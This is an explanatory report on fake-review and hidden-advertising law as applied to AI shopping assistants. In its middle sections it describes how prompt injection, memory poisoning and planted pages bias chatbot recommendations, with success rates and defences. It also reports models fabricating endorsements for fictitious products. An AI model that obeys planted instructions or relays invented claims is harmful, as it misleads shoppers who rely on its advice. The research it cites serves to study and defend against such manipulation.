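# Fake review and hidden advertising law when AI systems read the reviews

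## How reviews reach buyers through AI systems

Consumer law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom prohibits sellers from passing off their own promotion as someone else's honest opinion. The bans cover fake customer reviews, endorsements that hide a seller's payment, and comparison sites that falsely claim to be independent. Legislators had in mind shoppers who read the reviews themselves and then decide what to buy. Many shoppers now ask a chatbot which product to buy, read an AI-generated summary instead of the reviews, or let a program place the order. Some sellers have begun to write content for these AI systems to read.

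### Fake reviews and why sellers pay for them

A fake review is one by someone who does not exist, did not use the product, or misstates their experience of it. According to Indicator, a publication on digital deception, most fake reviews are praise from sham accounts or from real people whom the business has paid or otherwise rewarded. Paid reviewers are harder to catch because they often buy the item normally, so the shop labels the review as from a verified buyer, and the seller refunds them after they post five stars.

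Much of the trade in fake reviews runs through review brokers, businesses that sell fake reviews or arrange for others to write them. *Five Stars Only*, Osborne's (2026) report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes a black market that operates openly. Sellers solicit five-star reviews on platforms such as Facebook in return for free products or commissions, and specialised websites coordinate individuals or bots to do the same. The reviews are cheap. Consumers Council describes an older investigation in which researchers for the British consumer group Which? posed as an Amazon seller, and a German firm offered them single reviews for 15 euros.

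Astroturfing is a wider term for paid or organised promotion made to look like the independent opinion of ordinary people. It includes forum posts and social media comments as well as reviews, and it doesn't require a broker. For example, employees of the Canadian telecoms company Bell posted ratings and reviews of Bell's own mobile apps. According to Mondaq, Canada's Competition Bureau concluded that the posts gave the impression of coming from impartial consumers, and Bell agreed to pay a penalty of C$1.25 million. The employees were real people who may well have used and liked the apps, but they didn't disclose that they worked for Bell. Lawyers call a link between endorser and seller, such as payment or a job, a "material connection" if it would affect how much weight people give the endorsement.

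A disguised comparison site hides the same kind of tie behind a ranking. For example, it may present a list of the ten best mattresses as the result of neutral testing when one of the mattress companies owns the site or pays for its place on the list. A comparison site can earn commission from sellers honestly if it tells its readers, and many do.

Sellers pay for fake reviews and hidden advertising because opinions affect sales. Osborne cites surveys in which reviews strongly influenced the decisions of about 70% of consumers. The most careful estimate of the effect comes from the consultancy Alma Economics, which trained a machine learning model for the UK's Department for Business and Trade to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. According to KPMG's (2023) summary, 11% to 15% of reviews for consumer electronics, home and kitchen, and sports and outdoors products on popular e-commerce platforms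 were fake. The UK government's account of the findings says consumers were 3.1% more likely to buy a product with well-written fake reviews, and 9.2% more likely if it cost over £80. It puts the yearly harm to UK consumers at £50 million to £312 million, a range whose top is about six times its bottom. The share of fakes is also uncertain because it depends on a classifier's predictions, and nobody has a list of which reviews are really fake. Other estimates of that share reach nearly 40%.

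The platforms' own counts are more recent, but they cover only the reviews the platforms caught. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google blocked or removed over 292 million Maps reviews in 2025 and published more than 1 billion. That is roughly one blocked or removed for every three or four published, though the 292 million broke Google's policies in various ways and were not all fakes. The review site Trustpilot removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, according to TechInformed, and 7.8 million in 2025, according to the results statement in DirectorsTalk Interviews' *Trustpilot delivers strong FY25 growth with expanding margins and AI momentum*. Trustpilot says fakes are increasing across the industry, but it has also improved its detection, so the two totals alone don't show how much of the increase is new fraud.

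### Three kinds of AI intermediary

An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between sellers and a consumer and summarises, recommends or buys. Some answer questions from the open web, some recommend products inside one shop, and some complete the purchase. One product can do more than one of these jobs, but the jobs differ in what the software reads and how much the consumer still sees.

ChatGPT, the largest question-answering chatbot, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), and many of them use it to research products and decide what to buy. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) promoted the feature as a way to avoid sifting through dozens of sites. OpenAI's help page *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists the sources ChatGPT uses, which are product data such as prices and descriptions from merchants and other providers,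 other third-party content, and what the model learned in training. Merchants can also send their catalogues directly to ChatGPT. Target, Sephora and Best Buy are among the retailers that have done so, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026).

The buyer sees a short list with pictures, or a table comparing price, reviews and features. ChatGPT may add a summary of what reviewers on public websites liked and disliked, and labels such as "Budget-friendly". OpenAI explains on its help page that this label might mean only that reviewers often mention good value, not that the price is the lowest. Fake reviews praising the price could presumably earn a product the label. OpenAI also warns on the page that "Reviews and ratings are not verified by OpenAI."

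A digest leaves out most of what a wary reader would use to spot a fake. Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, written for Which?, advises shoppers to avoid a retailer that has received many five-star reviews in a very short time. Someone who reads three lines on "common likes" can't see the reviews' dates, the reviewers' names or phrases that recur suspiciously often. Software could check these better than any shopper if it had the data and its developers had a reason to include the check. Unless it does, fake reviews get the same weight in the digest as genuine ones.

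For its *Study of 800K AI Responses*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive classified the sources that ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode cited. Trust and review sites made up 1.5% of citations when the question was general and 24% when the user was close to buying. The share of user-generated content rose from about 4% to 8% between the same two stages. A citation does not prove that the source changed the answer, and agencies of this kind have clients who want to appear in AI answers. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that reviews matter most when the user is about to buy.

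In October 2026, OpenAI stated on the same help page that ChatGPT selected product results independently and that no OpenAI partnership influenced them. By 5 December, OpenAI had removed both statements and stated there only that product results are not ads.

Assistants that recommend products inside a shop work in a more controlled setting. Amazon released Rufus in 2024 and renamed it Alexa for Shopping in May 2026. More than 300 million customers used it in 2025, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026). Amazon says the assistant draws on the product catalogue, customer reviews, customer Q&As, and material from across the web, including newspapers and magazines. Customers can ask it questions in the main search bar, and it writes buying guides, comparisons and summaries on search and product pages, according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026). Customers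 can still scroll down the product page to find the star average and full reviews. Amazon also says that customers who use the assistant are over 60% more likely to buy during that visit, but people who are about to buy have more questions, so the figure does not show that the assistant caused the purchases.

The shop also screens part of what its assistant reads. Amazon reports in *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* that it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025. A chatbot on the open web, by contrast, takes its reviews from sites that the AI company does not run.

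A shopping agent is an AI intermediary that can complete a purchase for its user. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for its Pro subscribers in the US, so that its agents can pay without access to the user's card details. Before each purchase, the user checks the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). That screen need not show any reviews, so the user may approve an item without seeing the star averages, forum threads or "best of" pages that the agent may have used to choose it.

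Buyers may stop taking even a brief look before a purchase. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. Amazon already lets Prime members choose an item and set a target price. If the price drops to the target within six months, the assistant buys the item and notifies the customer, who has 24 hours to cancel. Autonomous buying also faces commercial and local obstacles. Constantin notes that Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. According to Downes, fully autonomous buying is not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require active consent at the point of sale.

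### Relayed content and machine-directed content

Most of what an AI intermediary reads, such as Trustpilot reviews, forum posts and rankings of vacuum cleaners, was already available to people. Claims in this material are relayed content when they reach the consumer through the intermediary. If a relayed review is fake, it was fake before the AI system read it.

Machine-directed content is text or code placed for software to read and not meant to be seen by people. Much of it is harmless, such as a merchant's product feed or the labels in a web page's code that mark which number is the price. Some of it now appears to be advertising. One version of Time's *Inside the War on Fake Consumer Reviews* contains markup that seems to address AI agents, including a block from the Project Management Institute that is tagged as an agent ad and labelled as sponsored content. The label is accurate, but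 the person who asked the question will see it only if the agent passes it on.

Other machine-directed content only works if people do not notice it. Prompt injection is text planted in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction, for example a line in white letters on a white background. How often this works has to be measured by experiment. Generative engine optimisation, a young industry that shapes web content so that AI systems cite or recommend a client, produces both relayed and machine-directed content. A consultant who rewrites a public product page to answer common questions is producing relayed content, while one who adds a paragraph that only crawlers can find is producing machine-directed content.

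### The regulators

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and, since October 2024, a specific rule on reviews and testimonials. In the European Union, national authorities enforce the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which Parliament and Council have yet to consider. It would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), and the CMA's *Fake reviews guidance* covers both outright fakes and reviews whose writers conceal a reward.

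### Four practices by an air purifier seller

A hypothetical company sells air purifiers online. This product suits a dishonest seller because buyers can hear the fan but cannot easily tell whether the air is cleaner, so they have to rely on what others report. The company does four things.

- (A) It buys 400 fake reviews from a broker for its listing in a large online shop. At the old price of 15 euros each, that would cost 6,000 euros.
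- (B) It runs a "best purifiers" site that poses as independent and puts its own model first.
- (C) It pays people to recommend the purifier in allergy and home-improvement forums, and they do not disclose the payment.
- (D) It hides text on its product page telling AI agents to choose its purifier.

Practices A, B and C existed long before chatbots, and each still influences people who read the review, ranking or post themselves. When an AI system passes this material on to buyers, it becomes relayed content. The 400 reviews raise a star average and influence a review summary, and a chatbot draws on the ranking and the forum posts for its answer. Practice D is machine-directed from the start, and a shopper who reads the whole page will never see it.

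### Rules written for a human reader

US, EU and UK law all judge deception by its effect on human consumers. The US test is whether a claim is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, while the EU and UK tests consider the average consumer and their decision about a purchase. *AI shopping agents*, a briefing on UK law by the law firm CMS, describes the current framework as "designed around a human actively reviewing and placing an order". It finds the law much less certain when an agent carries out the transaction than when the agent only assists a human who does so. It gives the example of a shopper who asks an agent for a blue T-shirt in size XL from any store for £30 to £40 and never approves the particular shirt.

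The purifier company's first three practices are difficult for a regulator to connect to a shopper who reads only ChatGPT's summary. That shopper has not read any of the fake reviews. The sentence that misled them came from OpenAI's software, which drew on both genuine and fake reviews, so the regulator would have to trace the harm back through the software to the company.

Hidden text is a harder case because no consumer reads it. It may not even contain a false statement, since "choose this purifier" is an instruction, which is neither true nor false. If the agent buys without asking, it is also hard to say when, if ever, the shopper made a decision about this purifier. CMS raises the possibility of practices that consumers cannot see and that aim to trick their agents, but does not say how the law would treat them. It does suggest that, where an agent acts as the consumer's personal agent,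 giving the required product information to the agent might be enough. If that is right, deceiving the agent arguably counts as deceiving the consumer.

In March 2026 the CMA confirmed that consumer law applies to AI agents that retailers use, and that retailers are responsible for these agents even if another company designed them. But the purifier company's customers may be using a chatbot that belongs to neither the seller nor the shop. Downes points out that it is less clear who is responsible when a platform such as ChatGPT or Gemini misrepresents a product or sends someone to a fraudulent retailer.

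## How far planted content changes what AI systems recommend

The purifier company's four practices concern consumer law because they may change what people buy. When a shopper relies on an AI intermediary, their effect on the purchase depends on whether the fake reviews, the ranking, the forum posts and the hidden text change what the software recommends. In most experiments since 2025, such content did change recommendations, sometimes by a large margin. But the effect differs greatly between models and products, and many of the experiments used models that AI companies have since replaced. Field evidence shows that companies and fraudsters are already trying to influence real assistants, but it rarely shows how often they succeed.

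### Recognising generated reviews

An AI intermediary could ignore fake reviews if it could recognise them. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether people or language models can recognise them. They took 25 reviews of home and kitchen products from Amazon and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more in the same casual style, including typos. A representative sample of 300 UK adults judged which reviews were real. They were right 50.8% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, and language models did no better.

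People were too suspicious of praise and particularly bad at spotting fake negative reviews, which a seller might post about a rival. The language models instead accepted most reviews as real, which is a worse fault in a shopping assistant than too much suspicion.

The test was small, and o1 is now an old model. Newer models probably write fakes that are at least as convincing, but it is unclear whether they are also better at detecting them. The researchers also assumed that the 25 Amazon reviews were genuine, which nobody can confirm. Detectors built for the job may do better than general-purpose models. Meng and colleagues cite Salminen and colleagues (2022), whose specially trained model performed well where people struggled. They also cite later work suggesting that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the fakes is unknown.

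Shops have evidence beyond a review's text, such as purchase records, and Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy purchase verification. This would block reviews from a bot that never bought the purifier, but not from a paid reviewer who did buy it.

### Marketing claims, star ratings and labels

One sentence of marketing in a product listing can offset a price increase of a fifth when a language model chooses between products. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave language models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications. They added such a sentence to one product in each pair, then raised that product's price in steps. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the smallest percentage increase at which the model chose the promoted product in half of the trials or fewer.

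The price test separates claims that otherwise look equally strong. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with a strong best-seller claim in every trial, and it nearly always chose a product with one extra neutral sentence. The neutral sentence stopped affecting the choice at a price difference of about 2%, and the best-seller claim at about 13%. The table gives the price-equivalents that Buecheler and colleagues found for headphones.

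| Sentence added to the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |

Comparing these three models is fair because each almost always picks the cheaper of two identical products. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the best-seller at more than double the price, but price has little effect on its choices in general. The whole audit included 113,472 trials on seven models, and the main model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

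The researchers treated every claim as true of its product. The models could not check the claims, so a false one in the same words would have worked just as well. The models did respond to relevance. For GPT-4o, the audio experts' recommendation of a coffee machine was worth 1.9%, compared with 21.6% for a recommendation from suitable experts.

Somewhat newer models have the same weakness. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3 Pro and found that appeals to authority, marketing language and popularity claims made shopping recommendations less reliable, and that no model was consistently stable.

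The most useful experiment for practice A, the 400 fake reviews, is an older one. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed an AI agent eight products on one page. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, star ratings, review counts and labels, in 500 arrangements for each of eight product types. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To separate the effect of each feature, the researchers fitted a standard choice model, which gives each product a score U, a weighted sum of its price, rating, position and other features. The chance of choosing product j is exp(U_j) divided by the sum of exp(U) over all eight products.

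An extra 0.1 stars raised a product's chance of being selected from 10% to between 15% and 20%, depending on the model. If the purifier has 2,800 genuine reviews that average 4.2 stars, adding 400 five-star fakes brings the average to 4.3. For about 6,000 euros, the company could therefore increase its sales by 50% to 100% among shoppers who use such agents. With fewer genuine reviews, the same 400 fakes would raise the average further. The agents in this experiment saw only the star average and the number of reviews, so the experiment did not test how persuasive the reviews' text is.

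Allouah and colleagues also found that a "Sponsored" label cut the same product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 8% or 9%, while an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised it to between 20% and 43%. Sellers therefore have an incentive to run practices B and C without disclosure, because disclosing a payment loses some sales and passing off promotion as independent approval could gain many more.

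Honest persuasion can also change what agents buy. In the same study, an AI system rewrote product descriptions to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent features. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but in a quarter of the cases the product's share of sales rose substantially, by up to 23.6 percentage points. A regulator therefore can't infer deception just because a seller's text changed an agent's choice.

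### Planted pages and forum posts

The fake comparison site (B) and the paid forum posts (C) reach a chatbot when it searches the web. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) took 247 questions, not specifically about shopping, with five web pages for each. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one of the five pages to include a specific false claim, backed by fabricated authority and fake citations. Three open models, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout, then answered from all five pages. An answer counted as a full success if it simply asserted the false claim and as half a success if it hedged, and the average success rate was 55.7%. Zheng and colleagues had dropped about three quarters of their original questions because the rewritten pages failed a quality check, so the figure applies to competent forgeries.

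*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) tested product recommendations directly, on 12 models. Luo and Chen collected real search results, mostly in Chinese, for 225 products, with ten pages for each. In the top three pages, they replaced the main brand with an invented one. The models never recommended the invented brands after reading the original pages, but did so 42.7% of the time on average after reading the altered ones. The rate was 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, 20.9% for GPT-5.4, 40.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 73.8% for the worst open model. More capable models were not reliably safer. A smaller test in English gave similar results for most models.

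How often the models recommended fictional products depended as much on the type of product as on the model. They recommended fictional restaurants 82% of the time, but fictional phones and computers only 23% of the time. The rate for home appliances, the category closest to air purifiers, was 30%. Rates were lowest in markets where the models recommended the same real brands.

A single altered page misled six open models between 2% and 27% of the time when it was the first search result, but had almost no effect in any lower position. More than half of the first results came from forums, blogs and similar sites where anyone with an account can post, so practice C is an easy way to reach that position.

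Luo and Chen altered pages that already ranked well, so their experiment does not show how hard it is to make a page rank well. They cite a China Central Television exposé, broadcast on 15 March 2026, about firms that seeded fake reviews online. These firms could get a fake brand into the top recommendations of mainstream Chinese assistants within hours.

Models also added false claims that appeared in none of the planted pages. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended a fictitious screen protector with phrases like "frequently recommended in V2EX-style technical communities". In such a case, the seller caused the recommendation but didn't make the claim that persuaded the shopper.

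A seller is more likely to promote a real but mediocre product than an invented one. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested the effect of promoting such products, using 600 shopping requests for six kinds of product, including home air purifiers. They chose products that were not the best match for the user, rewrote one seller-controlled page for each in 22 ways, and compared the results with those for an honest version of the page. Some rewrites hid a drawback, some falsely claimed that the product met a requirement, and some presented the seller's page as an independent buyer's guide, which is practice B. The most effective attack raised the product's chance of reaching the top three by 83.2 percentage points. Attacks also increased the rate of top recommendations that broke one of the user's stated requirements, by up to 63.8 points. Typical effects were smaller than these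 maximums.

All these experiments used controlled set-ups, but BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested the public products. On his own little-read website, he published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it as fact, he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*.

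Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival ranking with herself on top, but it failed. Germain thinks his version won because the BBC and several blogs had by then mentioned it, even though the BBC article said it was false. Nobody had written about the subject before him, so his success is weak evidence about crowded markets like air purifiers. But he also found companies' self-promotion, including a fake study of a medical product, in AI answers about health and personal finance.

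### Hidden instructions and fake shops in use

Practice D, text that tells the agent which product to choose, is prompt injection. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), reviewed in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), used it to bias the recommendations of two public assistants, Bing Copilot and Perplexity. In their tests, planted text could make an assistant promote one seller's products and disparage competitors'. As more sellers planted text, recommendation rates fell for all of them. A seller may still feel compelled to take part, because staying out while competitors do it is worse.

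Microsoft (2026) found real companies trying to influence AI assistants in a more lasting way, by planting recommendations in an assistant's memory so that it would favour them in later conversations. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and identified 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. One of the companies sold security products. The user saw only a link or button offering an AI summary. Free software tools make the technique easy to copy.

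Microsoft did not measure how many attempts succeeded. It reports that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Microsoft's report gives a regulator good evidence of what the companies intended but weak evidence of harm to consumers.

Fraudsters have also got fake shops into chatbot answers, and at least one buyer lost money as a result. In Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026), the scam-checking service Ask Silver describes asking ChatGPT for popular bags from the British retailer Russell & Bromley. Some of the links led to copies of the retailer's site with discounts of up to 80%. Such sites take payment for goods that never arrive, and they were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations, according to National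 Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*. Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT* is a first-person account of ordering swimwear from a fake shop that the chatbot had recommended.

National Trading Standards, a UK enforcement body, suggests that criminals may have corrupted the models' training data. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT found the sites when it searched the web. OpenAI told Retail Gazette that it had removed the sites from its search index, which would not help if the problem were in the training data. It also told Tom's Guide that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in shopping results.

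### How well technical defences work

Zheng and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that the search stage filtered out 98.2% of traditional search spam. Content written to influence the model that composes the answer still got through.

General-purpose safety filters do little against such content because they look for things like toxic language, which a fluent false claim about a product doesn't contain. The best of the three filters that Zheng and colleagues tested cut the success rate by 3.2 percentage points. Their own detector, trained on examples of deceptive rewriting, cut it by 26.5 points, to about 29%, with almost no loss in answer quality. It also worked on pages rewritten by a different model, GPT-5.5. But it was trained on laboratory fakes, and sellers who know about it will presumably try to evade it.

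A simpler defence is to instruct the model to be careful, but the evidence conflicts. Wen and colleagues found that asking for clear support for important claims reduced harmful promotion by up to 15.1 points. Making the model check each claim against supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking the products reduced it by up to 39.2 points. Luo and Chen told models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands, but the models recommended invented brands more often, by 10.5 points on average and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A likely reason is that Wen and colleagues' models could find other sources that contradicted the seller, while no source contradicts a newly invented brand.

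Luo and Chen also tried recommending only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages. This removed 90% of the fakes and 52% to 73% of the legitimate recommendations. Putting professionally edited pages ahead of shops and forums lost no legitimate recommendations, but lowered the rate for six open models only from 50.4% to 42.1%.

Practice A needs a different defence because fake reviews often repeat the same empty praise. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) proposes merging reviews that make the same point about a product, so that repetition adds little weight. An advantage of this method is that the system doesn't have to identify fake reviews, which people and models both do badly.

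The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes a method that compares retrieved documents with each other and reduces the success of some attacks by up to about 80%. It also warns that too strict a filter against promotion would penalise small publishers who describe their own products honestly. An AI company can therefore do much more than install a standard filter, but no law could reasonably require it to keep out all planted content.

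### Variation between models and runs

The same tactic can help a seller with one model and hurt the seller with another. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models that are now old. Being listed first raised a product's chance of selection by 90 percentage points with GPT-4.1 Nano and lowered it by 35 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Promotional nudges had more consistent effects. When products had matching prices and ratings, the nudges shifted choices by 10 to 60 points on average in 14 of the models.

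An update can also reverse an effect. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row when Google replaced the preview version with the official release. Effects vary even within one model. When Buecheler and colleagues reworded the shopper's request without changing its meaning, the price-equivalents of strong claims moved by up to about 8 points. The price-equivalent of a single best-seller claim ranged from 10% to over 26%, depending on the pair of headphones.

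Laboratory figures also don't carry over directly to the apps shoppers use. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most research relies on questions written by researchers and on direct access to the models. Consumer apps add their own search and filters, which might weaken an attack or let through something researchers never tested.

Under the general tests of deception in US, EU and UK law, a practice must be likely to affect consumers' decisions, but it doesn't have to work every time. By that standard, the evidence is strongest for fake reviews that raise a star average, false claims of popularity or expert approval, and planted pages that reach the top of the search results. It is weak for vague praise and false scarcity, which barely affected the models in the price experiment. Hidden instructions have worked on real assistants, but how well they work now depends on defences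 that AI companies keep changing.

An individual shopper has a harder case to prove than a regulator, because a planted page that changes one answer may not change the next. Testing the chatbot again months later may not help, since the company may have replaced the model by then.

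## US deception law and its record on reviews, endorsements and rankings

Before the US rule on reviews took effect in October 2024, the FTC brought its cases under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". It used this ban against bought reviews, rankings for sale and hidden complaints. The FTC does not have to prove that a seller meant to deceive anyone or that any shopper was actually deceived. But Section 5 gives it limited power to make a company pay for a first violation.

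### The deception test

Congress did not define "deceptive" in the Act, so the meaning comes from decided cases. The FTC (1983) condensed them into a policy statement, written as a letter to the chairman of a House committee. Two commissioners dissented, but federal appeals courts now apply the same test. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

- It involves a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
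- The consumers it would mislead are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, which means that it is likely to affect what they choose or do.

If the purifier company states that its machine removes 99% of pollen, the words themselves establish what it claimed. To find an implied claim, the FTC reads the whole advertisement. Listerine's label put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" just before a line recommending the mouthwash for colds and sore throats. The FTC concluded that the two lines together implied that Listerine could prevent or cure colds. Sometimes the FTC also needs evidence of how people understood the message, such as a survey. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked crafts sold in Alaska because its own lawyers had not shown that buyers took them for handmade local work.

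A fake review makes a claim about the product, which might be true, and also implies that a customer wrote the review from experience. A seller can't defend the review by arguing that five stars are only an opinion. The FTC generally leaves honest opinions and obvious exaggeration alone, but it acts on opinions that the speaker doesn't honestly hold or that misrepresent their basis. Accurate information elsewhere on the page may not help the seller either, because in the FTC's view a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

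The law does not protect people from every misunderstanding. In the FTC's example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker can still use the name. But a reasonable reading doesn't have to be the majority's. A practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive, and if an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, the seller is liable for the false one.

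When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers the effect on a reasonable member of that group. Its examples are terminally ill people, who may be more susceptible to promises of a cure, and doctors, who know more than the public. The purifier company's posts in allergy forums (practice C) would presumably count as targeting people with allergies, some of whom badly want relief.

The FTC presumes that a claim is material if the seller made it expressly, or if it concerns health, safety, cost or whether the product works. The seller may offer evidence against the presumption. Without the presumption, the FTC may need its own evidence, for example that people pay more for products with the advertised feature. The FTC considers consumers injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception, whether or not their preference is sensible. A company that spends 6,000 euros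 on reviews would have trouble arguing that reviews don't affect buyers' choices.

The FTC is more cautious about suing over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. That reasoning doesn't apply to an air purifier, which is expensive, rarely bought and hard for buyers to judge.

The FTC does not have to prove that a seller intended to deceive. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, took the same three elements from recent appeals court decisions and added that the FTC need not show that a claim deceived any particular consumer. Evidence of intent still makes a case much easier, because the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. An email ordering fake reviews is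 therefore very useful to the agency's lawyers.

### The unfairness test

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, which need not involve a false statement. For these, Congress did write a test into the Act. The FTC must show that

- the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers,
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves, and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

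The FTC's home insulation rule shows how unfairness differs from deception. It requires sellers to test their insulation by a set method and disclose the result in advertising. The FTC based the general duty to disclose on unfairness. A seller who gave no figure had not necessarily misled anyone, but buyers couldn't protect themselves without a standard measurement for comparing products.

Fake reviews easily meet the second condition, since people can barely tell them from real ones, but the other two are harder to meet. Under the deception test, it is enough that the buyer would probably have chosen another purifier. Under the unfairness test, the FTC must show substantial injury and weigh it against any benefits, which is difficult if the purifier works and the price is fair. The FTC has mostly treated review fraud as deception, which requires less proof.

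### The Endorsement Guides

The FTC's EndorsementGuides explain how the deception test applies to reviews, influencers and rankings (*Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, 16 CFR Part 255, last revised in 2023). The Guides interpret Section 5 and are not separate law, so to win a case the FTC must prove that a company's practice was deceptive or unfair, not just that the company departed from the Guides.

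An endorsement is a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion or experience of someone other than the seller. In 2023 the FTC extended the definition of an endorser to people and institutions that only appear to exist, including invented reviewers. A customer who buys a dog food and praises it online is not endorsing it in this sense, because she has no connection to the manufacturer. Her review becomes an endorsement if she posts it on the manufacturer's site and the manufacturer features it on the homepage. A fake negative review of a rival is not an endorsement, but it can still be deceptive under Section 5.

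Endorsements must reflect the endorser's honest opinion, and someone presented as a user of the product must have used it. The seller is responsible for what the endorser claims. If a customer in an advertisement says that an air purifier ended her asthma attacks, the company needs scientific evidence that the purifier can do this, and other customers' stories don't count as evidence. Adding "results not typical" rarely helps, because when the FTC tested such disclaimers, it found that people still took the results as typical.

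The most important rule for practice C is the duty to disclose a material connection. Under the FTC's current Guides (2025), these connections include money, free products, family ties, and even the chance of winning a prize or appearing on television. A seller has to disclose the connection if a significant minority of the audience does not know of it or expect it.

Whether an endorser has to disclose payment depends on what the audience expects in that setting. A film star who praises a food in a television commercial doesn't have to mention the fee, because viewers assume there is one, but a tennis player paid to praise an eye clinic on a talk show does, because viewers may take the remark as ordinary conversation. In an FTC example very close to practice C, an employee of a robot manufacturer recommends its products on a discussion board without disclosing the job. The employee should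 disclose it, and the employer should train its staff and monitor posts that it ordered or has reason to know about.

**"Clear and conspicuous."** The disclosure itself must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Online it should also be unavoidable. The FTC gives several examples of disclosures that fail:

- An influencer mentions the payment only on a profile page.
- The endorsement is visible in the post, but the disclosure appears only after a click on "more".
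- A label in small white text sits on a light background for five seconds.
- The disclosure is clear on a computer but not on a phone.
- The advertisement is in the customer's language and the disclosure is in English, which the customer can't read.

All of these concern what a person sees or hears.

Disclosing a payment doesn't always stop a review from being deceptive. If a manufacturer pays genuine buyers $20 each for reviews that have to be positive, the reviews are deceptive even if they all mention the $20, because the buyers had to give a positive verdict to be paid. If the buyers are free to criticise the product, disclosure can be enough. But according to the FTC, if these rewarded reviews materially raise the star average, the seller probably needs another disclosure beside the average, which matters for shoppers who only look at the stars.

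The same reasoning applies to rankings. A headphone review site that sells higher rankings is deceptive even if it discloses that manufacturers pay it, because the payments determine the order. Disclosure is enough only when the payments are commissions that do not affect the ranking. The FTC also describes a trampoline maker that runs a review site in the name of a trampoline institute. The site is deceptive because it falsely appears independent. The purifier company's "best purifiers" site (practice B) is deceptive for the same reason.

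In 2023 the FTC added a broader principle that sellers should not buy, suppress, boost, edit or report reviews in ways that misrepresent what customers think of a product. This applies even to reviews that are not endorsements. For example, a seller may break the law by asking customers for feedback privately and then inviting only the happy ones to post public reviews.

### Five cases from 2019 to 2023

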